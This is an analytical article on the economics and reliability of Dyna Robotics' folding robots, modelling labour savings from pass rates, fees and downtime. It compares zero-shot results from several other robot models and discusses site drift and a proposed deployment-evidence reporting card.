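The robot saves labour only if q is greater than s/h. With the first row's times, the threshold is 12%, so DYNA-1 is clearly useful despite its 54% reject rate. With ten seconds of inspection, the threshold is 40%, and DYNA-1 is barely above it.

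The first row amounts to 11 hours of folding by hand over an 18-hour shift. Inspecting and refolding still take about 2 hours 45 minutes with DYNA-2 and more than seven hours with DYNA-1. DYNA-2 therefore saves about one employee's full working day, which a manager can take off the schedule. DYNA-1 saves less than half a day, which is harder to turn into money because the employee still has to come in.

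The calculation also assumes that a person refolds the rejects. Staff could instead shake them out and put them back on the robot's stack. If shaking out a napkin takes two seconds, a restaurant that needs 500 napkins a day would save about 2.2 hours of work with DYNA-1 and 3 hours with DYNA-2, compared with 1.2 and 2.6 hours if staff refold the rejects by hand. Under a flat monthly fee, the extra robot time costs the restaurant nothing, so a customer whose robot is idle half the time gains less from a higher pass rate. Putting rejects back on the stack works only if a napkin that failed once is no more likely than others to fail again, and one with a badly shrunken hem may fail repeatedly.

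### The fee, the hours and the interruptions

Din Tai Fung's *Bun Prep (PM Shift)*, an advertisement for a kitchen job in North America, lists pay of $22, presumably per hour. The job includes checking every item for consistency and presentation, so the chain probably wouldn't put napkins on its tables without looking at them. At $22 an hour and 30 days a month, the labour saved in the first row of the table is worth:

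| Robot's hours per day | Value per month at 46% | Value per month at 87% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $500 | $1,200 |
| 16 | $2,200 | $4,800 |
| 18 | $2,500 | $5,400 |

An employer's actual savings would be somewhat higher, because wages come with payroll taxes and other costs.

The hours a robot can work matter more here than the model it runs. Chef Robotics, which makes robots for food factories, avoided fast-casual restaurants at first for this reason. According to its *100 million servings and counting*, such a restaurant assembles meals for only about four hours a day, while production lines in food factories run for 16. A restaurant robot can work longer hours folding napkins than making burritos, because napkins don't have to be folded while the guest waits. It can fold through the night for lunch, until it has as many napkins as the restaurant needs.

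The customer has to weigh these savings against Dyna's monthly fee. Faisal gives no amount, but the cost of the hardware gives a rough idea of what Dyna has to charge. SiliconANGLE reported in 2025 that robots of this kind can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that Dyna planned to sell its own for an order of magnitude less. Spread over three years, a $40,000 robot costs about $1,100 a month and a $300,000 robot about $8,300, before maintenance and support. In the example, even a perfect pass rate would save only about $6,400 of labour a month, so the $300,000 robot could not pay for itself in three years, however much the model improved. Cheap hardware is therefore at least as important to Dyna's business as the jump from 46% to 87%.

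Interruptions and downtime reduce the savings further. The customer's monthly gain is

W · (H · N(qh − s)/3600 − I) − F

where W is the hourly wage, H the number of hours the robot actually runs in the month, I the hours that staff spend helping it, and F the fee. Suppose the robot is down for 10% of its 18-hour days, and staff spend four minutes per running hour freeing stuck napkins and loading new ones. Before the fee, DYNA-2 is then worth about $4,200 a month and DYNA-1 about $1,500. With an invented fee of $3,000, the customer gains about $1,200 a month with DYNA-2 and loses about $1,500 with DYNA-1. In this example, the higher pass rate makes the difference between a robot worth renting and one that the customer should send back.

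When an interruption happens can matter more than how long it takes to fix. An 18-hour shift probably includes hours when the restaurant is closed. If the robot jams at one in the morning and nobody arrives until six, the restaurant loses 440 napkins, even though the jam takes only a minute to fix.

This is why robot makers emphasise recovery from errors. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a robot from the French startup Gobano Robotics that folded towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate. Gobano says the robot's ability to recognise and correct its own mistakes is a core part of the system. The robot had 68% of a human worker's throughput, but DeGeurin notes that it can still appeal to a business because it doesn't need breaks or sleep.

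The advantage of a high zero-shot pass rate may also be temporary. According to Sacra, Dyna keeps improving the model with data from its deployed robots. If this training brings DYNA-1 up to DYNA-2's level at a site, the newer model benefits the customer only until then. In the example, the difference between the two models is worth about $3,000 a month before downtime. If the gap closed steadily over two months, DYNA-2's better start would be worth about $3,000 in total. It would be worth much more if DYNA-1 never caught up, or if a customer cancelled in the first week after seeing 54 rejects in every hundred.

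### When 87% is not enough

Removing the 13 rejects in every 100 napkins DYNA-2 folds is a nuisance, but otherwise customers would see them. Without inspection, a table of four would get at least one bad napkin about 43% of the time with DYNA-2 and 96% with DYNA-1. Din Tai Fung, which gives every dumpling 18 folds according to Restaurant Business, would probably not accept either rate.

A restaurant can stop inspecting once bad napkins are rare enough. Let c be the cost of one bad napkin reaching a guest, measured in seconds of an employee's time. Inspection costs s + (1 − q)h per napkin, and skipping it costs (1 − q)c. Skipping is cheaper if

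c < h + s/(1 − q)

With the same folding and inspection times as before, the limit at an 87% pass rate is 48 seconds, or about 29 cents at $22 an hour. At 99%, it is 325 seconds, or about $2. So raising the pass rate from 87% to 99% might be worth more than the four or five extra minutes per hour in the table, because it could remove the need to check every napkin.

The robot also has to fold enough napkins. If it attempts 1,600 a day and 87% pass, it delivers 1,392 good ones. To deliver 1,500, it would have to raise its pass rate to about 94% or speed up to one napkin every 38 seconds, or somebody would have to refold about 108 of the rejects. Whether Din Tai Fung's robots met the restaurant's needs depends on whether the chain's target was for good napkins or for all napkins folded.

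The formula also holds only if a person can fix the rejects. A person can refold a napkin or towel, but Dyna also wants its robots to chop vegetables, and a badly cut carrot can't be fixed. If each spoiled item wastes materials worth m, the saving per item falls by (1 − q)m. In the napkin example, DYNA-2 saves about 11 cents of labour per item at an 87% pass rate. If a spoiled item wasted a dollar of materials, the average waste would be 13 cents per item, and the customer would lose money even before paying any fee. At 99%, the waste would be one cent and the labour saved 13 cents. For jobs like this, Dyna needs a much higher pass rate than it does for napkins, or a way to detect mistakes before they become permanent.

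Finally, a customer's best alternative to the robot might be a machine rather than a person. Large laundries already use machines that feed and fold flat items. PlanetLaundry, a trade magazine, reports Dyna's claim that its arms can work alongside this equipment, fit into small back rooms and cost a fraction of what traditional automation does. A laundry with thousands of identical sheets will probably keep using the machine. The robot makes more sense for a small shop with many kinds of towels, if it can switch between them without losing much quality.

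### Best Western, Taku and hundreds of robots

Faisal reports that the same type of robot folds towels for Best Western, a hotel chain, but doesn't say how many hotels use it. That number matters because most Best Western hotels are independently owned, and an order from one doesn't commit the rest.

Dyna also faces more competition in towel folding. Gobano built its robot for laundry, while Dyna sells a general-purpose system, and a customer who only needs towels folded has no obvious reason to pay for other abilities. If Gobano's 99.5% counts acceptable towels and not just completed folds, its robot would save about 17% more labour per towel than one with an 87% pass rate, assuming the same folding and inspection times as in the napkin example.

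With a stationary robot, somebody has to bring the laundry and carry away the finished stacks, which can take more time than dealing with the occasional stuck napkin. Dyna's response is Taku, a wheeled robot introduced in September 2026 that is supposed to do this work too. TMTPost describes Taku putting dirty laundry into a washer, operating the machine, moving the load to a dryer, then folding the dry items and putting them on a shelf.

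A longer workflow saves more labour if it works, but it has more steps that can fail. If Taku did each of four steps correctly 87% of the time and the steps were independent, 57% of loads would get through without a mistake. Some mistakes, such as putting a wool sweater in a hot dryer, would be worse than a crooked fold. ABC News reports the company's list of tasks but gives no pass rates.

Taku's design is fairly conservative, with no legs or five-fingered hands. Ma told TMTPost that Dyna studies such hands only as basic research, because the hardware isn't mature enough for customers, and that people find them much harder to steer than grippers. A simpler design suits a company that rents out robots by the month, since Dyna pays for repairs and every extra joint is another part to maintain.

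Faisal says Dyna expects to have hundreds of robots deployed by the first half of 2027, in hotels, restaurants, factories, data centres and logistics firms. Din Tai Fung's American restaurants could use only a small part of that number. Jones, in *Din Tai Fung earns more per restaurant than any other chain*, cites counts of 16 and 17 American branches. Even with two robots in each, the chain would need about 34. Most of the other robots would have to go to places where Dyna has never worked.

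This makes zero-shot performance more valuable to Dyna than to any single customer. At Monster Laundry, Dyna's trainer was still in the shop about two months after the robot arrived. If 300 new sites each needed a trainer for two months, Dyna would pay for 50 years of trainers' work. If a trainer costs $6,000 a month, that is $12,000 per site, or the first four months of the invented $3,000 monthly fee. A model that reaches 87% on arrival might need a trainer for only a week or two, and Dyna could install robots as fast as it can build them. At 46%, the number of trainers would probably limit how fast Dyna could install robots.

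In the TMTPost interview, Ma says that Dyna chooses its technical problems with the goal of eventually deploying tens of thousands of robots. He also points out that Waymo and Tesla could demonstrate self-driving cars well more than ten years ago, but that it took a long time to get from there to a taxi people in San Francisco can order. Napkin-folding robots have an easier path because a bad fold doesn't injure anyone.

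### A $3 billion valuation without revenue figures

Dyna's valuation has risen quickly. Fortune reported a valuation of around $100 million in March 2025, when the company announced $23.5 million in seed funding. By September, it was more than $600 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dyna Robotics Raises $120 Million in Funding From Nvidia, Amazon* (2025). The $3 billion now under discussion would be about 30 times the March figure, after less than two years. Faisal relays that the venture firm DCVC is likely to be one of the lead investors. The round hasn't closed, its terms could change, and Dyna declined to comment.

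Faisal also notes that no revenue figures have been reported. Without them, or at least a fee and a number of robots, nobody outside the company can tell whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of the service. The rollout at Din Tai Fung suggests that one demanding customer found the robots worthwhile, but it doesn't show that Dyna makes money on them, because a young company can have good reasons to rent out robots at a loss. For example, according to Sacra, every deployment produces training data that improves the model for all customers.

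Suppose Dyna has 500 robots in the field by mid-2027 and charges the hypothetical $3,000 a month for each. Its annual revenue would be $18 million, and a $3 billion valuation would be about 167 times that. Dyna would need more than 8,000 robots to bring the ratio down to ten. So at this price, the valuation makes sense only if Dyna gets well beyond its 2027 target and a good part of the way to Ma's tens of thousands.

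This isn't unusual in the industry. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reports that Physical Intelligence, a rival that concentrates on models, was seeking at least $1 billion in October. Dyna at least has robots working for paying customers. Investors in both companies are betting mostly on robots that haven't been built yet. For Dyna, a large part of that bet is that pass rates at the next few hundred sites will be closer to 87% than to 46%.

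## How other robot models have done in unfamiliar places

Other groups have tested robots in unfamiliar places or conditions, with success rates from 0% to 99.1%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks and in how success was defined. The tests still help in judging Dyna's 87% pass rate, because some show how far performance falls outside the laboratory and why.

### Folding clothes in unseen homes

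The highest figure comes from Sunday, which makes a household robot called Memo. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that its model ACT-2 folded laundry in unseen homes with a 99.1% success rate, failing seven times in 785 attempts. Sunday did not post-train the model on any data from those homes. An attempt succeeded if the robot folded a garment and put it on the stack without help.

Sunday's own annotators graded the attempts using criteria set beforehand, and a second annotator reviewed every grade. The company published the videos, so anyone can regrade the attempts. The 95% confidence interval is 98.2% to 99.6%, or somewhat wider because garments in the same home share a bed and a lamp, so their results aren't independent. Sunday doesn't give the number of homes.

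Robot models had already reached high zero-shot success rates on simpler jobs. *Robot Utility Models* (2024) reports a 90% success rate on five tasks in 25 unseen environments. Laundry is a harder test because a crumpled shirt hardly ever looks the same twice.

Sunday also ran an experiment that is missing from Dyna's published results. It pre-trained versions of the model on different amounts of human data, gave each the same post-training, and tested them in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions:

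| Share of pre-training data | Success in familiar conditions | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without pre-training, the model performed almost perfectly in the places where it was trained but was almost useless elsewhere. DYNA-1's performance also dropped at customer sites, though less sharply, and in both cases the in-house results did not predict the results elsewhere.

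The table also suggests that pre-training data can close most of the gap without changing the type of model. But DYNA-1 was probably trained on the same human video as DYNA-2, and if so, its 46% pass rate means that plenty of data isn't enough for every model.

Each success rate in the table comes from 50 attempts, so the differences between 90%, 92% and 96% could be chance, and a model that scored 100% could have a true success rate as low as 93%. The uncertainty is larger for rates nearer 50%. *FabricBench* (2026), a cloth-handling benchmark that also aims for 50 attempts per result, puts it at about 14 points either way at 50%.

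The choice of data mattered as much as the amount. In a separate comparison, a model pre-trained on an eighth of Sunday's data, selected for quality, succeeded 75.6% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a model pre-trained on half of the data without that selection. This makes it hard to compare Dyna's million hours with another company's total.

### Why 99.1% and 87% can't be ranked

The 99.1% is closer in meaning to Dyna's 99.9% task success rate than to its 87% quality pass rate, because Sunday measured quality separately. Every finished fold started with five stars and lost one for each kind of flaw, such as edges more than two inches apart or a sleeve sticking out by more than two inches.

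| Standard | Folds that met it | Share of finished folds |
|---|---|---|
| Folded and stacked | 778 | 100% |
| At least four stars | 765 | 98.3% |
| Five stars | 574 | 73.8% |

ACT-2's quality pass rate is 98.3% if a customer accepts one flaw, well above DYNA-2's, and 73.8% if the customer accepts none, well below DYNA-2's. Even a five-star fold might not satisfy a restaurant, because a napkin could get five stars with its edges an inch and a half apart. On the other hand, a robot that takes clothes from a tangled pile has a harder job than one that takes identical napkins from a stack.

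Time limits and retries also affect the result. ACT-2 could retry, and its successful folds took a median of two minutes and 13 seconds. That may be fast enough in a bedroom while the owner is at work, but a factory test described below allowed the robot one minute per item. With that limit, more than 90% of ACT-2's successful folds would have counted as failures.

Retries can turn a mediocre grasp into an excellent success rate. Suppose a robot catches the corner of a shirt 60% of the time. If it can try five times, and the tries are independent, it will catch the corner in

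1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

of cases. *Fabrica* (2025) describes this effect in a robot that assembles parts. Allowing two or three tries per step instead of one substantially raised the share of steps it finished without help. Retries help much less with quality, because a robot that doesn't notice a crooked fold has no reason to start again.

The choice of task can reverse a ranking. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on RoboDojo, a broad robot benchmark. Astra's average success rate was 22.5%, about three percentage points higher than that of the best public robot model. When the task was pushing a T-shaped block, Astra succeeded 60% of the time and the best public robot model 0.7%. When it was building a tower, Astra succeeded 2% of the time and the best robot model 78.7%.

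To rank ACT-2 and DYNA-2, somebody would have to test both on the same laundry in the same rooms, with the same time limit and graders. Academic groups already run similar comparisons. In *RoboArena* (2025), a network of evaluators compares pairs of robot models on real robots without knowing which model is which.

### From the laboratory to the factory floor

Engineers at Siemens tried to use a robot model to pack small accessories in a factory in Erlangen, Germany, as Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*. The robot had to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable out of a bin and push it into the gap beside a product in a cardboard box. Nothing could stick up above the product, or the box wouldn't close.

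The team trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, on about ten hours of demonstrations from the factory, so this was not a zero-shot deployment. They also installed light panels and fixed the bin and the box in place. Even so, Zhu and colleagues wrote that the final success rate "did not meet expectations".

The text gives no final success rate, but it can be estimated from the percentages in the failure analysis. In each of two trials, the robot tried to empty a bin of 30 randomly placed bags. In one trial, 7.7% of the failed attempts involved a bad grasp, which is one in 13. The other percentages also fit 13 failures per trial. That would mean the robot packed about 34 of 60 bags correctly, or 57%. Twice as many failures would produce the same percentages, but the success rate would be only 13%, which is hard to believe because the model had done much better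 in earlier rounds.

In those rounds, the team had made the job easier, for example by putting fewer bags in the bin and laying them so that the robot could grasp them safely. The model had to succeed at least 70% of the time before the team moved on to a harder round. The robot and the room stayed the same, so most of the fall to about 57% probably came from the normal mess of production.

The most common failure, in 65% of failed attempts, was that some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. As with a crooked napkin, the robot had moved the item to roughly the right place, but somebody had to fix it. Quality was a large part of the problem, as it was with Dyna's robots. Counting all of these attempts as successes would raise the estimated success rate from 57% to 85%.

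Robots can do much better with easier objects. In another trial in Erlangen, a wheeled humanoid robot called HMND 01 moved 60 crates an hour for more than eight hours a day, according to Siemens. Assembly Magazine reports that its pick-and-place success rate was above 90%. The crates were rigid and opaque and came in only two sizes. Machine Design's *Flexible Robots, Messy Worlds* reports that Siemens prefers fewer, more tightly defined uses to general-purpose robots, partly because developers can train for them more reliably.

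Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation with a much wider range of tasks. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried π0, the predecessor of π0.5, in a kitchen in their laboratory. They improvised more than 300 trials with objects and requests that came to mind, and had no training data from the room. GRASP Lab's *Evaluating π₀ in the Wild* gives these results for some of the categories:

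| Type of task | Average progress | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 38.4% | 24% |
| Pouring | 52.3% | 24% |
| Opening and closing doors, drawers and lids | 37.8% | 28.5% |
| Folding fabric and paper | 47.0% | 19.4% |

Average progress, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, was 42.3% over all trials. The researchers stress that they ran the trials out of curiosity and not as a rigorous benchmark. They were impressed that a downloaded model did anything sensible in a new kitchen. π0 is also an old model. The version they used is related to π0-FAST, which is 18th in NVIDIA's RoboLab ranking. Their results are a useful record of how well zero-shot robots worked in 2025, but they don't measure how much performance drops in unfamiliar places, because the researchers didn't run the same tasks in familiar conditions.

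### Causes of the failures

Both teams found that the robot often couldn't see what it needed to. Zhu and colleagues trace a large share of failures to cameras with a poor view of the bag or the box. In the kitchen, π0 succeeded in all four trials of one task with both cameras clear, in two of four when the researchers blocked the side camera partway through, and in none of four when they blocked the wrist camera. The samples are small, but the difference between the first and last results is hard to dismiss.

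The models' lack of memory also caused problems. A person shakes the bag to settle the contents at the bottom, but a model that reacts only to the current image can't easily tell how many times it has already shaken the bag. The Siemens team left out the shaking and relied on gravity alone. π0 sometimes took hold of a drawer handle and then froze. Lack of memory may matter less for folding, because a half-folded napkin shows which fold comes next.

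π0 was also sensitive to wording. It never closed a toy toilet when told to "close the toilet", but always did when the instruction mentioned the white lid. This is unlikely to explain much of DYNA-1's poor result at customer sites, because a robot that folds napkins all day can use the same tested instruction everywhere.

A lack of precision is a more plausible explanation. In *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025), π0 succeeded at simple grasps about 60% of the time after further training. When it had to place objects precisely, it was off by up to 2.2 centimetres and 12.4 degrees. Errors of that size would spoil many folds.

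### A convenience-store model tested in a simulator

Telexistence, a Japanese company with more than 300 robots at convenience-store chains, wanted to know whether a world-action model would beat the vision-language-action models it already used. Dyna's site test addresses the same question. Telexistence worked with engineers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) to adapt DreamZero, the model from Ye and colleagues, to its own robot. AWS's *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store* reports the results.

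Despite the title, the success rates come from a simulator, in which the robot had to pick up a block of a given colour. The best version succeeded 45% of the time, although it had learned only from examples of placing blocks. A version that had learned from examples of picking them up succeeded 35% of the time. The model never succeeded in the simulator when it was trained on recordings from the real robot.

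AWS attributes the 0% mainly to mismatches between the recordings and the simulator. The joint positions covered different ranges, the real recordings used only the right arm, and the engineers had no mapping between the physical robot's joints and the simulated robot's. Human reviewers also rejected 91 of the 183 recordings as poor, for instance because the robot stood idle or picked up the wrong block.

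A result of this kind is weak evidence of how the robot would do in a shop. In *MESA* (2026), three models from the π0 family, trained on real robots, completed less than 2% of subtasks in a simulator they had not trained for, although such models can do useful things on real arms. For the cashier's job of picking up a bottle, the engineers had no simulator and measured only how closely the predicted movements matched recorded ones. AWS gives no success rate for the older models on either job, so Telexistence's question is still unanswered.

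In the trial, AWS found that a model with low prediction error could fail once it controlled the robot, while one with higher error could succeed. The prediction test uses recordings, so the model always gets the real robot's observations and its own small mistakes never accumulate. Dyna used prediction error to compare its models on 39 robot tasks, so that comparison may not show which model would control a robot better.

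Sunday's models, by contrast, had success rates that rose closely in line with falling prediction error, though Sunday compared only a handful of models. The two findings are compatible because Sunday's models differed mainly in the amount and quality of their training data, whereas the Telexistence versions had learned different movements. Dyna's four models are more like Sunday's, so their prediction errors are probably a decent guide to which model is better, but not to how many napkins would pass at a restaurant.

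The tests differ in almost every respect that matters for a comparison:

| Model | Task and setting | Attempts | What counted as success | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-2 and DYNA-1 | Unspecified work at new customer sites | Unknown | Finished item met the customer's criteria | On-site operators | 87% and 46% |
| ACT-2 | Folding clothes in unseen homes | 785 | Garment folded and stacked, with retries | Sunday's annotators | 99.1% |
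| π0.5 | Packing bags in a factory, after training there | About 60 | Bag and contents inside the box within a minute | Siemens project team | About 57% (estimate) |
| π0 | Improvised tasks in a laboratory kitchen | Over 300 | Task fully completed | GRASP Lab researchers | 19–29% in most categories |
| DreamZero | Picking up coloured blocks in a simulator | Unknown | Block task completed | Automated judge | 45% at best, 0% with real training data |

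Only the Dyna and Siemens tests took place where the work had to meet a business's own standard, and both had many quality failures. DYNA-2's 87% without any site data looks strong next to an estimated 57% after ten hours of site data. But a transparent bag in a pile of transparent bags is probably much harder to handle than a napkin, if Dyna tested napkins.

### What changes after the acceptance test

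Customers usually check a new robot before paying for it, but a robot that passes may still get worse, even if nobody changes its software. Jayaraj (2026) calls this "site drift" in *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment*, an opinion piece for The Robot Report. Jayaraj, who runs hardware engineering at the farm robot maker Four Growers, argues that robots at customer sites usually fail because of ordinary changes after sign-off, such as a camera shifting, a gripper losing stiffness, the customer moving a fixture, or dirt building up over weeks of shifts.

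Each change makes the job slightly different from the one the model learned. In the earlier example, with a 10-millimetre tolerance, an average offset of 6.6 millimetres gave a pass rate of 87%. If the camera then slips and adds 3 millimetres to that average, the rate falls to about 55%. The robot would still finish almost every fold, so the staff might not notice the problem until there were many rejects.

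Jayaraj gives no failure counts, and the other tests only partly support the argument. The Siemens engineers considered light and fixtures important enough to control. GRASP Lab found that π0's success could change dramatically with the camera's viewpoint, but the model tolerated some movement of the side camera during a task. ACT-2's success rate was 98% or higher on light, dark and coloured sheets, which suggests that good pre-training can make a model less sensitive to how a room looks, though it wouldn't stop a gripper from wearing out.

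According to Jayaraj, a technician should compare the last good cycle with the faulty one before blaming the model, and check the robot's position, the current its motors draw and the location of the fixtures. The comparison only works if the robot recorded both cycles. A restaurant could take the simpler precaution of counting the rejects in the first hundred napkins every Monday, since a pass rate measured once, soon after installation, doesn't show what the customer will get in month six.

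### What a deployment-evidence card would ask for

Takeshi Ando of Panasonic's research centre in Singapore has proposed a standard form for such information. Ando, in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, suggests that developers publish a "deployment-evidence card" with their results. It would cover:

- **Site.** The robot, the real or simulated place, the length of the test, the number of trials, the time needed for setup and calibration, and the conditions the robot can't handle.
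- **Workflow.** The effort needed to fit the robot into existing work, including custom software connections and hours of staff training.
- **Human help.** How often people stepped in, what they did, how long they steered the robot remotely, and how demanding this was.
- **Safety.** The system that monitors the robot, what the robot does when something goes wrong, whether it rejects unsafe instructions, and how fast it detects that it has left the conditions it can handle.

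The card also includes the time per task, delays in the robot's control system, energy use and the status of software updates. Developers would write "not measured" for anything they haven't measured. This takes almost no effort and keeps readers from assuming that a robot with a high success rate also needs little help.

Ando argues that good results in one area shouldn't make up for missing evidence in a critical one. The critical areas are safety, security, governance, updates and the robot's awareness of its limits. In a simple version of the rule, readiness is

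Ψ = G · Σ wⱼsⱼ

where sⱼ is the score in each non-critical area, wⱼ is its weight, and G is 1 if every critical area reaches its minimum and 0 otherwise. Suppose a towel-folding robot averages 0.9 in the non-critical areas, but its safety evidence scores 0.4 where the minimum is 0.6. An ordinary average might still look good. Under this rule, the robot's readiness is zero until somebody collects the missing evidence.

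Updates belong on that list because a new model can lose abilities the old one had. Dyna's customers get model updates as part of their monthly fee, so a pass rate for one version of DYNA-2 may not apply to the next. The card includes questions about whether the developer reran its tests after an update and whether it can restore the previous version.

The card's entries for basic performance cover success without human help, completion time and the number of steps in a task, but surprisingly not the quality of the finished work. Dyna could enter a 99.9% success rate for both models without reporting that one of them produced 54 rejects in every hundred items. Sunday proposes its own reporting standard, called a "Solve", which includes quality and requires developers to state the range of conditions and how much extra data or adjustment each new site needs. A customer would be better off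 with both the card and the Solve standard.

Ando acknowledges that the approach has not been validated on a large scale and that field records can contain personal data or a customer's trade secrets. The proposed test is to fill in cards at the start of several pilots and see whether they predict how often people later have to step in. Until somebody does this, it is hard to know which entries deserve the most attention or where to set the minimum scores.
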